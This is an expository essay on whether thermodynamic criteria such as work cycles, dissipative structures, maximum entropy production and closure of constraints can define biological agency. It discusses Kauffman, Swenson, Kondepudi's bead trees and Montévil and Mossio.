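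An enzyme selects which reaction happens, but unlike a piston, it does not by itself make the process do work. If A and B simply turn into C and D, the free energy is lost as heat, much as the gas's free energy is wasted when it rushes into a vacuum. In Kauffman's example, the reaction does work on something else only in the fourth step, when D binds and forces the channel open. A cell therefore needs constraints that couple one process to another as well as constraints that select which reactions happen.

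A cell starts with a working membrane and a set of enzymes inherited from its parent. As it grows, it builds a rough copy of every constraint it needs, including the ones that do the building, and then divides.

### Reproduction plus a work cycle

In the 2003 paper, Kauffman defines an autonomous agent as a self-reproducing system that can perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle. He explains work cycles with the ideal heat engine that the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in 1824. The engine is a cylinder of gas that somebody moves between a hot body and a cold one. If these are at 373 and 298 kelvin, and the cylinder holds one mole of gas, a cycle could go as follows:

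1. Touching the hot body, the gas doubles its volume and does 2.15 kilojoules of work.
2. Touching neither body, it expands further and cools to 298 kelvin.
3. Touching the cold body, it shrinks to half its volume as somebody pushes the piston in, which takes 1.72 kilojoules.
4. Touching neither body, it shrinks further under the piston, warms to 373 kelvin and is back where it began.

The work in the second and fourth steps cancels out, so each cycle yields about 0.43 kilojoules of net work. The engine produces this net work because a cool gas takes less work to compress than a hot one. The cycle links the spontaneous expansion to the compression, which has to be driven.

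Kauffman drew a handle on the cylinder to show that something has to move it at the right moments. In a real engine, gears and valves do this. If they moved the cylinder through the steps in reverse, the engine would work as a refrigerator. Kauffman says physics has concepts of matter, energy, entropy and information but no theory of this kind of organisation.

*Autonomous Agents*, another chapter of *Investigations*, explains why the definition requires a cycle. A cannonball might knock over a steel beam, which hits a lever, which throws a ball into the air. To repeat this, someone would have to reload the cannon, stand the beam up and put the ball back. An engine, like Bauer's muscle but unlike his spring, is ready to go again at the end of its cycle.

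### A hypothetical molecular agent

To show that a chemical system could satisfy the definition, Kauffman invented one. By 2003 chemists had made self-copying molecules and molecular motors, but according to Kauffman nobody had put the two together. His system has these parts:

1. *A molecule that copies itself.* A single strand of DNA six bases long, a hexamer, binds two strands of three bases each, called trimers, and joins them end to end. The hexamer's sequence is its own complement, so the new strand is a copy of the old one. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski had made a DNA hexamer copy itself in this way in 1986.
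2. *A fuel.* Left alone, the copying stops at equilibrium. Kauffman therefore couples it to the breakdown of pyrophosphate, a pair of linked phosphates, into two single ones. This reaction releases free energy and drives the copying past its equilibrium.
3. *A way to remake the fuel.* An electron absorbs light and jumps to a higher energy. As it falls back, the energy it loses links the single phosphates into pyrophosphate again, with one of the trimers as the catalyst.
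4. *Chemical gears.* Single phosphates bind to the hexamer and make it a better catalyst, so once copying gets going, it speeds up. Pyrophosphate blocks the catalyst that remakes it, so recharging starts only when the fuel has run low.

The system takes in trimers and light and produces hexamers, while phosphate circulates between its linked and single forms. This circulation is the work cycle. The surplus hexamers also store free energy, which a more advanced system could use to correct copying errors, as cells do. *Autonomous Agents* calls the system a flashlight if everything runs in reverse, since it would then break hexamers into trimers and give off light.

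The same chapter reports a computer simulation by Kauffman and four colleagues, with thirteen adjustable constants for the reaction rates and other properties. The full system reproduced its DNA more efficiently than the copying reaction did alone, and with some settings the level of pyrophosphate rose and fell rhythmically, like the pressure in an engine. The gain in efficiency is not very surprising, because the copying reaction alone cannot use light. But the simulation shows that the parts can work together if molecules with the right couplings exist.

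It is less clear that the system is an agent. It has no boundary, and Kauffman says that a working version would need its molecules confined to a small space or a surface. It also does nothing like swimming towards glucose. If trimers ran short on one side of the vessel, it could not move to the other side or even detect the difference. So the example meets the definition but seems to lack the ability that the definition was meant to capture.

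### Engines, mules and flames

| System | Reproduces? | Performs work cycles? | Agent by the 2003 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car engine | no | yes | no |
| Active bacterium | yes | yes | yes |
| Dormant spore | can, once revived | can, once revived | yes |
| Mule | no | yes | no |
| Virus particle | only inside a cell | no | no |
| Candle flame | arguably | arguably | unclear |

The definition correctly excludes the car engine, which runs through thousands of cycles a minute but builds no part of itself. It also includes the spore, which was a problem for Bauer's law, because the definition requires only that a system be able to do these things.

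Kauffman's definition requires an agent to reproduce, so it wrongly excludes most mules. A mule finds water, avoids predators and refuses to cross bridges it dislikes, but it is almost always sterile. Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, an interview for Edge, says that the definition holds for all free-living cells "excepting weird special cases". Pointing out that the mule's cells divide would make the cells agents, but not the animal that does these things. Such cases are not rare among animals, since most worker ants never reproduce and people past a certain age no longer do.

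A flame is hard to classify. Flames reproduce in a loose sense, since one candle can light another and the heat of burning vaporises the wax that will burn next. *Autonomous Agents* excludes systems whose copying only runs downhill. This rules out von Kiedrowski's hexamer without its fuel, and a peptide from Reza Ghadiri's laboratory that joins two fragments, 15 and 17 amino acids long, into a copy of itself. A flame's chemistry runs downhill too, but a candle also warms the air above it, which rises, cools near the ceiling and sinks again. Like Carnot's gas, this air takes in heat at a high temperature, gives it up at a lower one and returns to where it started. Kauffman counted a net circulation of phosphate as a work cycle, so it is hard to see why a circulation of air should not count. One could answer that the air isn't part of the flame, but the definition gives no way to draw the flame's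 boundary.

### Does reproduction do any work in the definition?

Work cycles are common in nature. Sunlight lifts water from the sea, rain falls on hills, and rivers wear down rock as they return the water to the sea. Without the reproduction requirement, the definition would include this cycle and every engine and refrigerator, which are plainly not agents.

Requiring agents to be able to reproduce does not explain why the systems that meet this requirement are agents. The antibiotic cephalexin stops *Escherichia coli* bacteria from dividing, and they grow into long filaments that still swim towards food. If swimming up a glucose gradient made them agents before, it is hard to see why they would no longer be agents. The ability to reproduce matters more in the history of a lineage. Kauffman and colleagues point out that a heart both pumps blood and makes sounds, and that pumping is its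 function because natural selection favoured hearts for it. That selection required the animal's ancestors to reproduce, but the animal itself need not be able to. A mule is usually sterile, yet its heart has the same function as a donkey's.

Reproduction probably seemed essential because a cell that copies itself must be able to build all its own constraints, but a cell that only replaced its worn-out parts could do this too. Herrmann-Pillath (2011), in *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis*, recasts Kauffman's agent as a "self-referential heat engine", which does work on its own capacity to work. This definition, which is close to Bauer's formulation of 1935, includes the mule, because its body constantly rebuilds its muscles, and excludes the car engine, which only wears itself out.

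### Later versions

Kauffman's own revisions went in two directions. He first added conditions. Kauffman and Clayton (2006), in *On emergence, agency, and organization*, give five, each of which they consider necessary for minimal agency and which they believe are sufficient together:

- reproduction by autocatalysis, in which a system's own products speed up their production;
- work cycles;
- boundaries around the individuals that reproduce;
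- work that builds constraints, which in turn make more work possible;
- choice and action that have evolved to respond to food or poison.

The third condition rules out the flame, and also the molecular system of 2003 unless somebody puts it in a container that divides. The fifth adds the missing action, which Kauffman and colleagues describe in terms of "yuck" and "yum". A poison molecule binds to a receptor and restricts its movement, which sets off signals inside the cell, and the cell moves away. At a minimum, an agent must be able to tell yuck from yum and to approach or flee.

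The mule still fails to qualify, since reproduction remains a condition. The word "evolved" creates another difficulty. Suppose a chemist built an exact molecular copy of a natural bacterium from scratch. It would swim towards glucose just as well, but it would not count as an agent because its responses would not have evolved. Kauffman and Clayton could reply that the design had evolved elsewhere, but then the condition would concern the design's origin rather than what the cell can do.

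His later work instead moves towards a single condition. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* (2025) describes systems in which constraints A, B and C channel the release of energy in processes 1, 2 and 3, and these processes rebuild A, B and C. Such systems are *constraint-closed*. According to the abstract, they perform work cycles and are therefore agents that can sense, orient, decide and act.

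This lowers the threshold considerably. According to the abstract, collectively autocatalytic sets, groups of molecules that catalyse one another's formation, achieve constraint closure, and chemists have made such sets, including some made of DNA. But in *Autonomous Agents*, a set of two DNA hexamers that catalyse each other's formation was not an agent, because it only ran towards equilibrium and performed no work cycle. Unless the chemistry has changed, either the earlier verdict was wrong or "work cycle" now has a weaker meaning than it did. The step from work cycles to sensing and deciding is even weaker, because a set of molecules could rebuild itself for as long as its ingredients lasted without responding to anything.

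The newer approach also gives a different answer for viruses. Outside a cell, a virus particle has no metabolism and performs no work cycle. Some viruses that infect bacteria hold their DNA at a pressure of tens of atmospheres, which helps push it into the next host, but this works only once, and molecular motors inside the previous host did the loading. So by the 2003 definition the particle is not an agent. The 2025 paper describes autocatalytic sets as "Kantian wholes", which exist for and by means of their parts. The essay *The Architecture of Life* uses the same idea to classify viruses as alive, because inside a cell a virus's parts bring about more such parts, which assemble into new viruses. But the host's ribosomes do most of the building, using the host's ATP, so it seems better to treat the infected cell, and not the virus, as the system that does the work.

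### Is work already defined in terms of agents?

All these versions assume that work can be defined without mentioning agents, though physicists have often mentioned them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852) about the waste of mechanical energy "available to man". James Clerk Maxwell, in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, defined available energy as "energy which we can direct into any desired channel" and dissipated energy, such as the disordered motion of molecules, as energy that we cannot get hold of.

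Wallace (2023) develops a modern version of this idea in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*. He treats thermodynamics as a theory of control, mostly about the changes that someone can bring about in a system from outside rather than what the system does when left alone. Work is the energy that the controller supplies to the system or gains from it. If the controller must be an agent, then defining an agent as something that does work is circular.

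Kauffman was aware of part of this problem. Work requires distinct regions, one of which can push on another, and in *Propagating Organization* he asks "by what or whom" these regions are distinguished. In *Autonomous Agents* he concedes that he defines work, constraint and task in terms of one another. He hopes that this circle is "virtuous", as he thinks it is for force and mass in Newton's physics. But physicists can measure forces and masses and check Newton's predictions against the results, while nobody has a comparable way to measure tasks.

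A better reply is to define work without mentioning a controller. In the cylinder, let x be the position of the piston and F the force that the gas exerts on it. The work done by the gas is the sum of F times each small change in x, and any other energy that enters or leaves the gas is heat. This definition applies whether or not anyone is holding the piston. Even on Wallace's account, a raised weight, a flywheel or a battery can store the extracted work, and none of these is an agent.

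This removes the circularity, but someone still has to decide which motions count as ordered. The choice is obvious for a piston, because a single number describes how about 10²⁴ atoms move together. The choice is less obvious for an ion pump, which moves five ions at a time while water molecules collide with it from all sides. Wallace notes that thermodynamics alone cannot in general cleanly divide the energy passing between parts of a system into work and heat, because it sets limits on processes without describing them. To say which part of a cell does work on which, we also need to know the mechanism.

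According to Wallace, whether entropy increases depends on how finely someone can control a system. A being that could steer single molecules, such as Maxwell's demon, could undo changes that are irreversible for everyone else. But even complete control over every molecule would not allow a cycle whose only effect was to turn heat from a single body into work, so this part of the second law does not depend on the controller. This helps Kauffman, whose definition requires a work cycle, because a system that keeps doing work in cycles needs more than surroundings at one uniform temperature, whatever level of detail one chooses.

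How much work a system can get from a given source also depends on how the system is built. In an example from *Propagating Organization*, a partition divides a box containing one gas molecule and a tiny windmill. If the molecule and the windmill are on opposite sides, opening a window in the partition can let the molecule through to turn the blades. If they are on the same side, the molecule hits the blades from every direction and produces no net rotation.

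Food provides a similar case. L-glucose is the mirror image of ordinary glucose, and burning either releases the same amount of free energy, but *E. coli* can grow only on ordinary glucose because its proteins do not fit L-glucose. The energy in L-glucose is therefore unavailable to *E. coli*, though a furnace could use it. This difference depends on the shapes of molecules, so a chemist can establish it without first deciding whether the bacterium is an agent.

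## Non-living structures that persist by using up energy

Some constraints form without a person or a cell to build them. When enough energy passes through a liquid or air, the flow can form a pattern that then channels the flow. The chemist Ilya Prigogine named such patterns *dissipative structures*, because they exist only while they dissipate free energy. Some re-form after damage, and a few move towards their energy source. Dissipative structures are the hardest cases for any energy-based criterion of agency, because they contain nothing alive and nobody designed their shape.

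### Convection cells

A *Bénard cell* forms in a shallow layer of liquid above a heat source. While the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, heat passes upwards through random collisions between molecules, and the liquid stays still. Past a certain temperature difference, the layer divides into cells in which hot liquid rises in one place and cool liquid sinks in another. Swenson (2023), in *A grand unified theory for the unification of physics, life, information*, explains the change roughly like this:

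1. Warm liquid is less dense than cool liquid, so a small parcel that chance motion carries upwards is lighter than the liquid around it and tends to go on rising.
2. The parcel loses heat on the way. If the temperature difference is small, it cools before it gets far. If the difference is large enough, the parcel brings heat to the top faster than its surroundings can absorb it.
3. The surface above the parcel becomes warmer than the surface beside it. This difference draws the hot liquid sideways and makes room for more to rise.
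4. The liquid cools at the surface, sinks, warms up at the bottom and rises again.

For a layer between two plates, physicists calculate the threshold with the Rayleigh number, which compares buoyancy with the viscosity and heat loss that resist it:

Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is how much the liquid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, ν is the viscosity divided by the density, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through the liquid. Convection starts when Ra reaches about 1,708. Water 5 millimetres deep reaches that value when the bottom plate is about one degree warmer than the top, and water twice as deep needs only an eighth of that difference.

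### Hurricanes

A hurricane goes through roughly the same four steps as Carnot's engine, a comparison that the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel worked out in the 1980s:

1. Air near the sea spirals in towards the low pressure at the storm's centre. It expands as the pressure falls, but the sea keeps it warm and loads it with water vapour.
2. Near the centre the air rises, expands and cools. The vapour condenses into rain, which releases heat and keeps the air buoyant.
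3. About 15 kilometres up, the air flows outwards and slowly loses heat to space as infrared radiation.
4. Far from the centre, the air sinks and warms up as the pressure on it rises.

In a hurricane where the sea is at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and the outflow is at 200 kelvin (−73 °C), each joule of heat can yield at most 1 − 200/300, or a third of a joule, of work. Some of this work drives the winds, which typically lose about 1.5 trillion watts to friction. Faster winds evaporate more water, and the extra vapour brings more heat into the storm, so the winds help supply the energy that keeps them going.

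### A law of maximum entropy production

The second law of thermodynamics implies that entropy will rise but not how fast. Swenson proposes a further law, the *law of maximum entropy production*, under which a system takes whichever available path or combination of paths raises entropy fastest, given the constraints. *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* (Crecraft, 2023) gives the example of a mixture of methane and oxygen. The gases react very slowly until a spark switches them irreversibly to burning, which produces entropy much faster.

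In a Bénard cell, heat flowing at a rate J from a bottom at temperature T₁ to a top at T₂ produces entropy at the rate J(1/T₂ − 1/T₁). If 10 watts pass through a still layer with its bottom at 310 kelvin and its top at 300, it produces about 1.1 millijoules per kelvin of entropy each second. If convection doubles the heat flow at the same temperatures, entropy production doubles too. Swenson argues that ordered flow always produces entropy faster than disordered flow, so order should arise whenever it can. On this view, physics leads one to expect life rather than making it an improbable exception. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution* (2025) applies a similar principle to the origin of life.

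Swenson also claims that Bénard cells refute Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained the second law statistically and called it infinitely improbable for molecules all to move together. But Boltzmann was describing an isolated gas in a box, so his claim doesn't apply to a layer of liquid on a heater.

Some evidence supports the principle. According to *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), the climate scientist Garth Paltridge found in the 1970s that maximising entropy production in a model of the atmosphere gave temperatures close to the measured ones. But Crecraft quotes Paltridge as saying in 2009 that the idea had no "immediate practical value in itself".

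### Beads that move towards more current

The most lifelike example comes from *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system* (Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon, 2015). The researchers put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres across, into a 15-centimetre dish with 60 millilitres of viscous oil. They hung one electrode about 4 centimetres above the oil and placed a ring-shaped one in it. They then applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts and measured currents of 25 to 100 microamps.

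At about 26,000 volts the beads left the centre of the dish and lined up in strings. When one string touched the ring, the current jumped and the beads formed a tree with swaying branches. The experimenters calculated the rate of entropy production as the voltage times the current divided by the temperature (VI/T). At 26,000 volts, 50 microamps and 295 kelvin, this is about 4.4 millijoules per kelvin per second. The trees' shapes varied greatly from trial to trial, but they reached virtually the same rate.

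The experimenters then interfered with the trees in several ways:

- *Gates.* With the upper electrode off-centre, some positions along the ring gave more current than others. Two plastic gates confined a tree to a low-current stretch, where it moved back and forth. When a gate opened, the tree moved to a place with more current.
- *Tilting.* Tilting the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds pushed a tree out of its high-current position. Once the dish was level, the tree went back.
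- *Coating.* A coating on part of the ring raised its electrical resistance. A tree moved up to the edge of the coated part and then backed away.
- *Regrouping.* The experimenters arranged 20 beads into several short trees and tilted the dish for 10 seconds. The beads tended to regroup into longer trees, which carry more current.
- *Damage.* When the experimenters cut off a branch, the beads rejoined, sometimes in a new shape, and the current returned to its earlier level.

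The current also holds the tree together, and the tree falls apart when the voltage is turned off. The tree moves to where the current is higher, and so towards what sustains it, much as an animal moves towards food. The University of Illinois' *Nanotubes self-organize and wiggle* reports a similar result with carbon nanotubes in a fluid.

It is less clear that the trees move towards higher entropy production as such. The voltage was constant and the oil's temperature varied by less than 0.1 kelvin, so the calculated entropy production was the current multiplied by a constant. Kondepudi and colleagues accept that current or resistance would also describe the behaviour, and chose entropy production because it applies to more systems. Earlier researchers, working with hundreds of smaller beads, had described the same kind of system as moving towards *minimum* dissipation.

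The trees also don't reliably find the best arrangement. They can get stuck in one that is only better than similar arrangements until something disturbs them. A tree that follows the electrical forces acting on it at each moment would behave this way. An experiment could test this by putting a stretch of high resistance between a tree and a much better position and checking whether the tree ever crosses it.

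### Pellets and droplets that propel themselves

*Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* (Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon, 2020) describes irregular pellets of benzoquinone, an organic compound, that float on water and slowly dissolve. The dissolved benzoquinone changes the surface tension unevenly around each pellet, which pulls the pellet across the water. Several pellets gather into a flock, which tends to move to cleaner water. A pellet dissolves at a rate proportional to C₀ − C, where C is the concentration of benzoquinone in the water and C₀ is the most that the water can hold. It dissolves twice as fast in clean water as in half-saturated water, and also produces entropy faster.

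The paper calls this foraging, but food rebuilds an animal, whereas clean water destroys a pellet sooner. The flocks also respond to influences unrelated to dissolving. When one pellet contained magnetic material, the whole flock moved under a magnet and stayed there, although a magnet provides neither heat nor cleaner water.

Oil droplets can follow chemical gradients too. In 2010 the chemist Bartosz Grzybowski's laboratory put droplets containing a fatty acid into a small maze filled with alkaline solution, with an acid-soaked gel at the exit. Acid spread from the gel and created a gradient through the maze. The fatty acid lowers surface tension more where the solution is more alkaline, so surface tension differed between the two sides of a droplet. This difference moved the droplet towards the gel, often by the shortest route. Unlike a rat that finds food at the end of a maze, a droplet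 that reaches the gel does not renew its supply of fatty acid.

A team in Scotland went further and made droplets evolve. According to Grant's *Evolution in Oil Droplets*, the researchers mixed four chemicals into more than 200 types of droplet and selected among them for how they behaved in water. The droplets' behaviour came to meet a standard that the researchers, rather than the droplets, had set.

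### Matter that comes to absorb more work

In *Book Excerpt from Every Life is On Fire*, the physicist Jeremy England describes how matter under a repeated push might come to match patterns in its surroundings. This idea, *dissipative adaptation*, starts from a result in statistical physics. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

P(path)/P(reverse path) = e^(Q/kT)

P is the probability that the system follows a particular path, given where it starts, and Q is the heat it gives off along the way. The reverse path has the same movements in backward order, and the push runs backwards too. A change that gives off 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse.

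Suppose particles keep forming and breaking bonds while something shakes them. Some arrangements respond strongly to the shaking, as a swing does when someone pushes it in time, and so absorb more work. The extra energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement and then leak away as heat. Going back would require heat to gather again in the right place, so the new arrangement tends to stay. Over time, the particles end up in arrangements that were easy to reach by absorbing work and are hard to leave.

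England and colleagues tested this in a computer simulation in which particles randomly formed and broke spring-like bonds under an oscillating force. The network of springs came to resonate at the frequency of the force, so it absorbed more work.

The formula does not guarantee this outcome. A loud note can shatter a wineglass because the glass resonates at that pitch and absorbs work from the sound, but the fragments no longer resonate at that pitch, so they absorb less. Whether driven matter ends up absorbing more or less energy depends on which arrangements are available and how stable they are. Even when it absorbs more, the extra energy does not necessarily help it last.

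### Do these systems have ends?

The bead tree behaves in many of the ways that lead people to call a bacterium goal-directed. It reaches the same result by different routes, returns after a disturbance, backs away from worse positions and recovers from damage. Nobody programmed this behaviour, which helps the tree persist. Kondepudi and colleagues argue that the parts of a tree even have functions. The beads are all alike before a tree forms, but afterwards those at the tips collect charge from the surface of the oil and the others pass it on. Unlike a machine's functions, which come from whoever designs or uses it, these come from the tree's own tendency to carry more current.

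The proposed law behind that tendency has exceptions, so it isn't universal. If it were, goals would be part of physics. The 2020 paper itself describes one exception. When someone applies a constant voltage to a resistor, the resistor heats up, its resistance rises and the current falls, so entropy production falls too. An old-fashioned light bulb, for example, draws roughly ten times its normal current when first switched on.

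Even Bénard cells fit the law only under some conditions. Suppose an electric heater supplies a constant 10 watts to the bottom of the liquid, and the top stays at 300 kelvin. While the liquid is still, the bottom has to be at 310 kelvin for 10 watts to pass through. If convection doubles how well the layer carries heat, the bottom cools to 305 kelvin, and entropy production falls from about 1.1 to 0.55 millijoules per kelvin per second. The same ordered flow raises entropy production when the top and bottom temperatures are fixed instead.

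*Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states* (2007) presents a further counterexample to the principle from chemistry, a model reaction that switches from one steady state to another much as a liquid switches from conduction to convection. It also notes that most supporting studies had looked only at the first such switch, although stronger driving can produce several. *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014) gives another counterexample, from an equation that physicists use for many kinds of pattern. It adds that studies of maximum entropy production often maximise different quantities. Studies of the atmosphere, for example, count only the entropy that energy carries across boundaries.

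In the model in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, a structure evolves towards the highest rate of entropy production for the whole circuit, including the energy source, even after its own rate has peaked. The circuit's rate can rise while the structure's falls, so it matters which of the two is at a maximum. For example, if a 10-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm powers a structure with a resistance of 1 ohm, the structure dissipates 25 watts, out of 50 in the whole circuit. If the structure's resistance falls to a quarter of an ohm, it dissipates only 16 watts, while the total rises to 80.

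Swenson says that nobody has falsified the law in more than three decades. But the phrase "given the constraints" makes the law harder to falsify, because whenever a system fails to take a faster path, one can say that some constraint made that path unavailable. To test the law, someone would have to list the available paths before seeing which one the system takes.

### Burning fast and staying alive

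Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, object that a living thing that obeyed the law in the simplest way, by dissipating free energy as fast as possible, would approach equilibrium as fast as possible and so die. A hibernating black bear instead cuts its metabolism to about a quarter of its resting rate and lives on its fat for five months. A fire could release the same energy in an hour, more than 3,000 times as fast.

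Swenson partly anticipates this. A Bénard cell depends on its local temperature gradient and disappears when the heating stops, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food may go dormant or search more actively. Living things use stored energy and information to reach distant energy sources that a simple flow could not, which makes more total dissipation possible.

Froese and colleagues reply that the laws of thermodynamics do not depend on future outcomes. If a system takes the fastest path available now, the prospect of more dissipation next spring cannot explain why a bear burns its fat slowly this winter. Natural selection could explain it, since bears that saved energy left more descendants, but then the explanation is selection, not maximum entropy production. The same difficulty affects the origin of life. If maximum entropy production drove every step from simple flows to cells, each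 step would have had to dissipate energy faster than the last, which Froese and colleagues find implausible for systems that can hold energy back.

They also object that if an end is just a tendency to produce entropy, having ends makes no difference to what a system does, and they demand that end-directed behaviour be measurably different from behaviour without ends. *The Fourth Law of Thermodynamics (LMEP) and How It Makes the World*, a 2024 restatement of the theory, holds that end-directedness enters the world with the second law. In that case a stone rolling downhill and a cooling cup of coffee are both end-directed. One can use the word this way, but then it doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a stone. Swenson distinguishes them by "intentionality", which is behaviour under the control of meaning, so meaning rather than entropy production marks off living things.

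This distinction has a physical basis. Electrical forces move the bead tree, and differences in surface tension move the droplet. A bacterium in a sugar gradient swims using its own free energy and responds to the gradient as a signal, rather than being pushed by it. *E. coli* even swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food.

### Does a hurricane oppose anything?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that organisms have target states. A reviewer asked them whether hurricanes might have them too. They answered that hurricanes do no work against the increase of entropy and end themselves by using up all the energy available to them.

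The first half of this reply conflicts with the physics of a heat engine. If a hurricane did no work, friction would stop its winds and air would fill the low pressure at its centre. Lifting a kilogram of water vapour five kilometres takes 49 kilojoules. These are driven changes by the test of disconnection, since a hurricane that moves over land loses its supply of vapour and dies down. Total entropy rises throughout, as it does with organisms.

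A hurricane that stays in one place weakens itself, because its winds stir up cold water from below and can cool the surface by several degrees. But most hurricanes keep moving onto fresh warm water. They usually end because they reach land or colder sea, or because winds that differ with height pull them apart, and much of the tropical ocean is still warm at that point.

Organisms exhaust their supplies too. Yeast in grape juice ferments the sugar until none is left or the alcohol stops it. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they depended on in winter. Nearly all of them starved in the following months. So the fact that something exhausts its own supplies doesn't show that it lacked purposes.

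Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, make a more careful case. They accept that self-organising flows tend to maximise dissipation and that using up a gradient is no problem as long as the gradient remains available. Their argument relies more on two other points. Such a flow can spread by disturbing neighbouring regions but cannot replicate, and its form results entirely from the gradient and the materials, with no individual self as its source. The point about replication would also count against a sterile animal such as a mule. The point about form is better, though it needs care, because a cell's form also depends on its materials and energy supply. Unlike the flow, a cell also has molecules that it made earlier and that affect what happens next.

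García-Valdecasas and Deacon also say that self-organising systems may return to an earlier pattern after a disturbance has passed, but do no work to counter the disturbance. The tilting experiment fits this description, since the bead tree returned to its earlier pattern only after the dish was level. But when *E. coli* gets too hot, it makes extra proteins that refold or break down damaged ones while the heat continues.

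A bacterium can change its source of energy. Given both glucose and lactose, *E. coli* typically uses the glucose first and then makes the enzymes it needs to use lactose. A hurricane over cold water has no second source of energy and cannot build what it would need to use one. The bacterium can switch because its genes, membrane and existing enzymes remain when the glucose runs out, whereas a hurricane's winds and low-pressure centre last only a few days without the flow of heat that produced them.

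## Self-maintenance as closure of constraints

Hurricanes and bacteria both use free energy, but a bacterium uses some of it to replace the membrane, pumps and enzymes that direct its energy use. Several biologists and philosophers, including Kauffman in his later work, think this is the difference that matters for agency.

### From autopoiesis to basic autonomy

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed an early version of this view in the 1970s. They called it *autopoiesis*, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, metabolism makes the membrane, which holds together the molecules that metabolism needs.

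In 1974 Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer simulation on a grid. A catalyst turns substrate particles into links, which join into a closed chain around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the chain but links cannot. When a link in the chain breaks down, a spare link from inside can drift into the gap and repair it. Making links takes no energy in the simulation and the catalyst never wears out, whereas in a real cell making a lipid takes free energy and every catalyst eventually decays.

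In 2004 Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno objected that autopoiesis was too abstract and left out the matter and energy that self-production requires. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, similarly object that Maturana and Varela described organisms as open to energy and matter but closed in their organisation, without explaining how the two are connected. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, adds that non-living autocatalysis already has the defining features of autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela might have minded this less than their successors do, because, as Mossio and Bich (2014) point out, they held that autopoietic systems have no goals.

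Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno proposed *basic autonomy* instead, which a system has if it manages the flow of matter and energy through itself so as to control both its own construction and its exchanges with its surroundings. A cell needs a boundary that lets some substances through and keeps others in or out, because a sealed sphere of lipids would starve its contents and one full of holes would lose them. The cell also has to build that boundary from materials it takes in. For this reason, Ruiz-Mirazo (2014), in *Protocellular autonomy*, says autonomy means that a system generates its own rules of operation, including those for dealing with its environment, not that it is independent. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2010) say that life needs open-ended evolution as well as basic autonomy.

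### Constraint, dependence and closure

Words such as "manage" and "control" are still vague, and using them comes close to assuming an agent. Montévil and Mossio avoid them by defining closure in three steps. They draw on Kauffman's work–constraint cycle and on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who separated what a process uses up, such as a sugar molecule, from what makes it happen, such as an enzyme. For Rosen, an organism is a system that produces within itself everything that makes its processes happen.

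**Constraint.** C is a constraint on a process that turns A into B, at a timescale τ, if:

1. at τ, the process has a different outcome, as far as B is concerned, under C's influence than without it;
2. at τ, the process leaves unchanged those features of C that make the difference.

Enzymes meet both conditions. One reaction that cells use to make the building blocks of RNA has a half-life of about 78 million years in plain water, but with its enzyme it takes a few hundredths of a second. The enzyme changes while it is bound to the reacting molecule, then returns to its original state. It breaks down over days or weeks. It is therefore a constraint at the timescale of the reaction, but not at much shorter or longer ones.

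ATP fails the second condition for any reaction that consumes it. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart meets the condition, even though it gives energy to the blood. The energy comes from fuel in the muscle cells, which they count as part of the process. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which a single beat leaves almost unchanged.

A constraint C₁, acting at a timescale τ₁, **depends** on C₂ if C₂ constrains, at a timescale τ₂, a process that produces the features C₁ needs for its role. For example, ribosomes join amino acids into an enzyme in the order given by a messenger RNA. Neither the ribosomes nor the RNA is used up, so the enzyme depends on both. The dependence is *direct* if no later process contributes to the same feature. Other proteins often help a new enzyme to fold, so its shape depends directly on them and only indirectly on the messenger RNA.

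**Closure.** A set of constraints is closed if:

1. each member depends directly on at least one other member;
2. each member has at least one other member that depends on it, directly or indirectly;
3. the set does not divide into two smaller closed sets.

A bacterium may need the glass flask it grows in, but the flask is not part of the closed set because the bacterium does nothing to maintain it. Energy and matter can still enter and leave freely, since closure concerns only the constraints. Montévil and Mossio thus connect openness and closure, which Maturana and Varela had described without connecting.

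By this definition, a refrigerator is not closed, because it does not make its own compressor or seals. A mule is closed despite being sterile, because closure does not require reproduction. Montévil and Mossio claim that every organism is closed, but they do not claim that everything closed is an organism.

### An enzyme, a membrane and a pump

In a simplified example, a cell has a fixed supply of ribosomes, genes and food, and three constraints that need constant renewal. Its pump moves proteins rather than ions, using ATP to thread newly made enzymes into the membrane, where they work.

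| Constraint | Process it directs | Depends directly on | First thing to fail without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | the last step in making membrane lipids | pump | replacement of lost lipids |
| Membrane | the folding of new pump proteins | enzyme | new pumps take the wrong shape |
| Pump | the insertion of new enzymes | membrane | new enzymes never reach their place |

In *E. coli*, the transporter that brings in lactose depends on the membrane around it. If the membrane lacks the bacterium's most common lipid, part of the transporter ends up the wrong way round, and the transporter can no longer pump lactose against its concentration gradient.

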